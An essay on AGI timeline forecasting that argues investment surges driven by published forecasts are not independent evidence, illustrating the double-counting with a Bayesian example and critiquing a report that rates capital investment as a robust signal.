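Forecasters have good reasons to treat investment as evidence about AI timelines. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, cost roughly $500 million over a decade, and companies that spend hundreds of times that in a year presumably have some reason to. A participant in the online discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* argued that anyone who would expect AGI later after a market crash should also expect it sooner after a boom. This is correct but incomplete, because forecasters first have to consider why investors are spending.

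Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, and thinks a surge in investment is twice as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. When she sees a surge, she should raise her estimate to 46%. But if investors were only acting on her forecast, the surge is not new evidence about AI. If she publishes the 46% anyway and investors spend more in response, updating the same way again would take her to 63% without any new evidence.

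Investment prompted by forecasts of short timelines can bring AGI closer by paying for compute, and a forecaster should count that effect. But she shouldn't also treat the investment as independent evidence that AGI is near. The effect and the evidence are hard to separate in practice because investors rarely say which forecasts influenced them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges this problem but still rates capital investment as a highly robust signal, partly because of its independence. That rating seems too high. Better performance on difficult tasks is stronger evidence, even when investors paid for the improvement, because a model has to complete the tasks regardless of what anyone believes about timelines.
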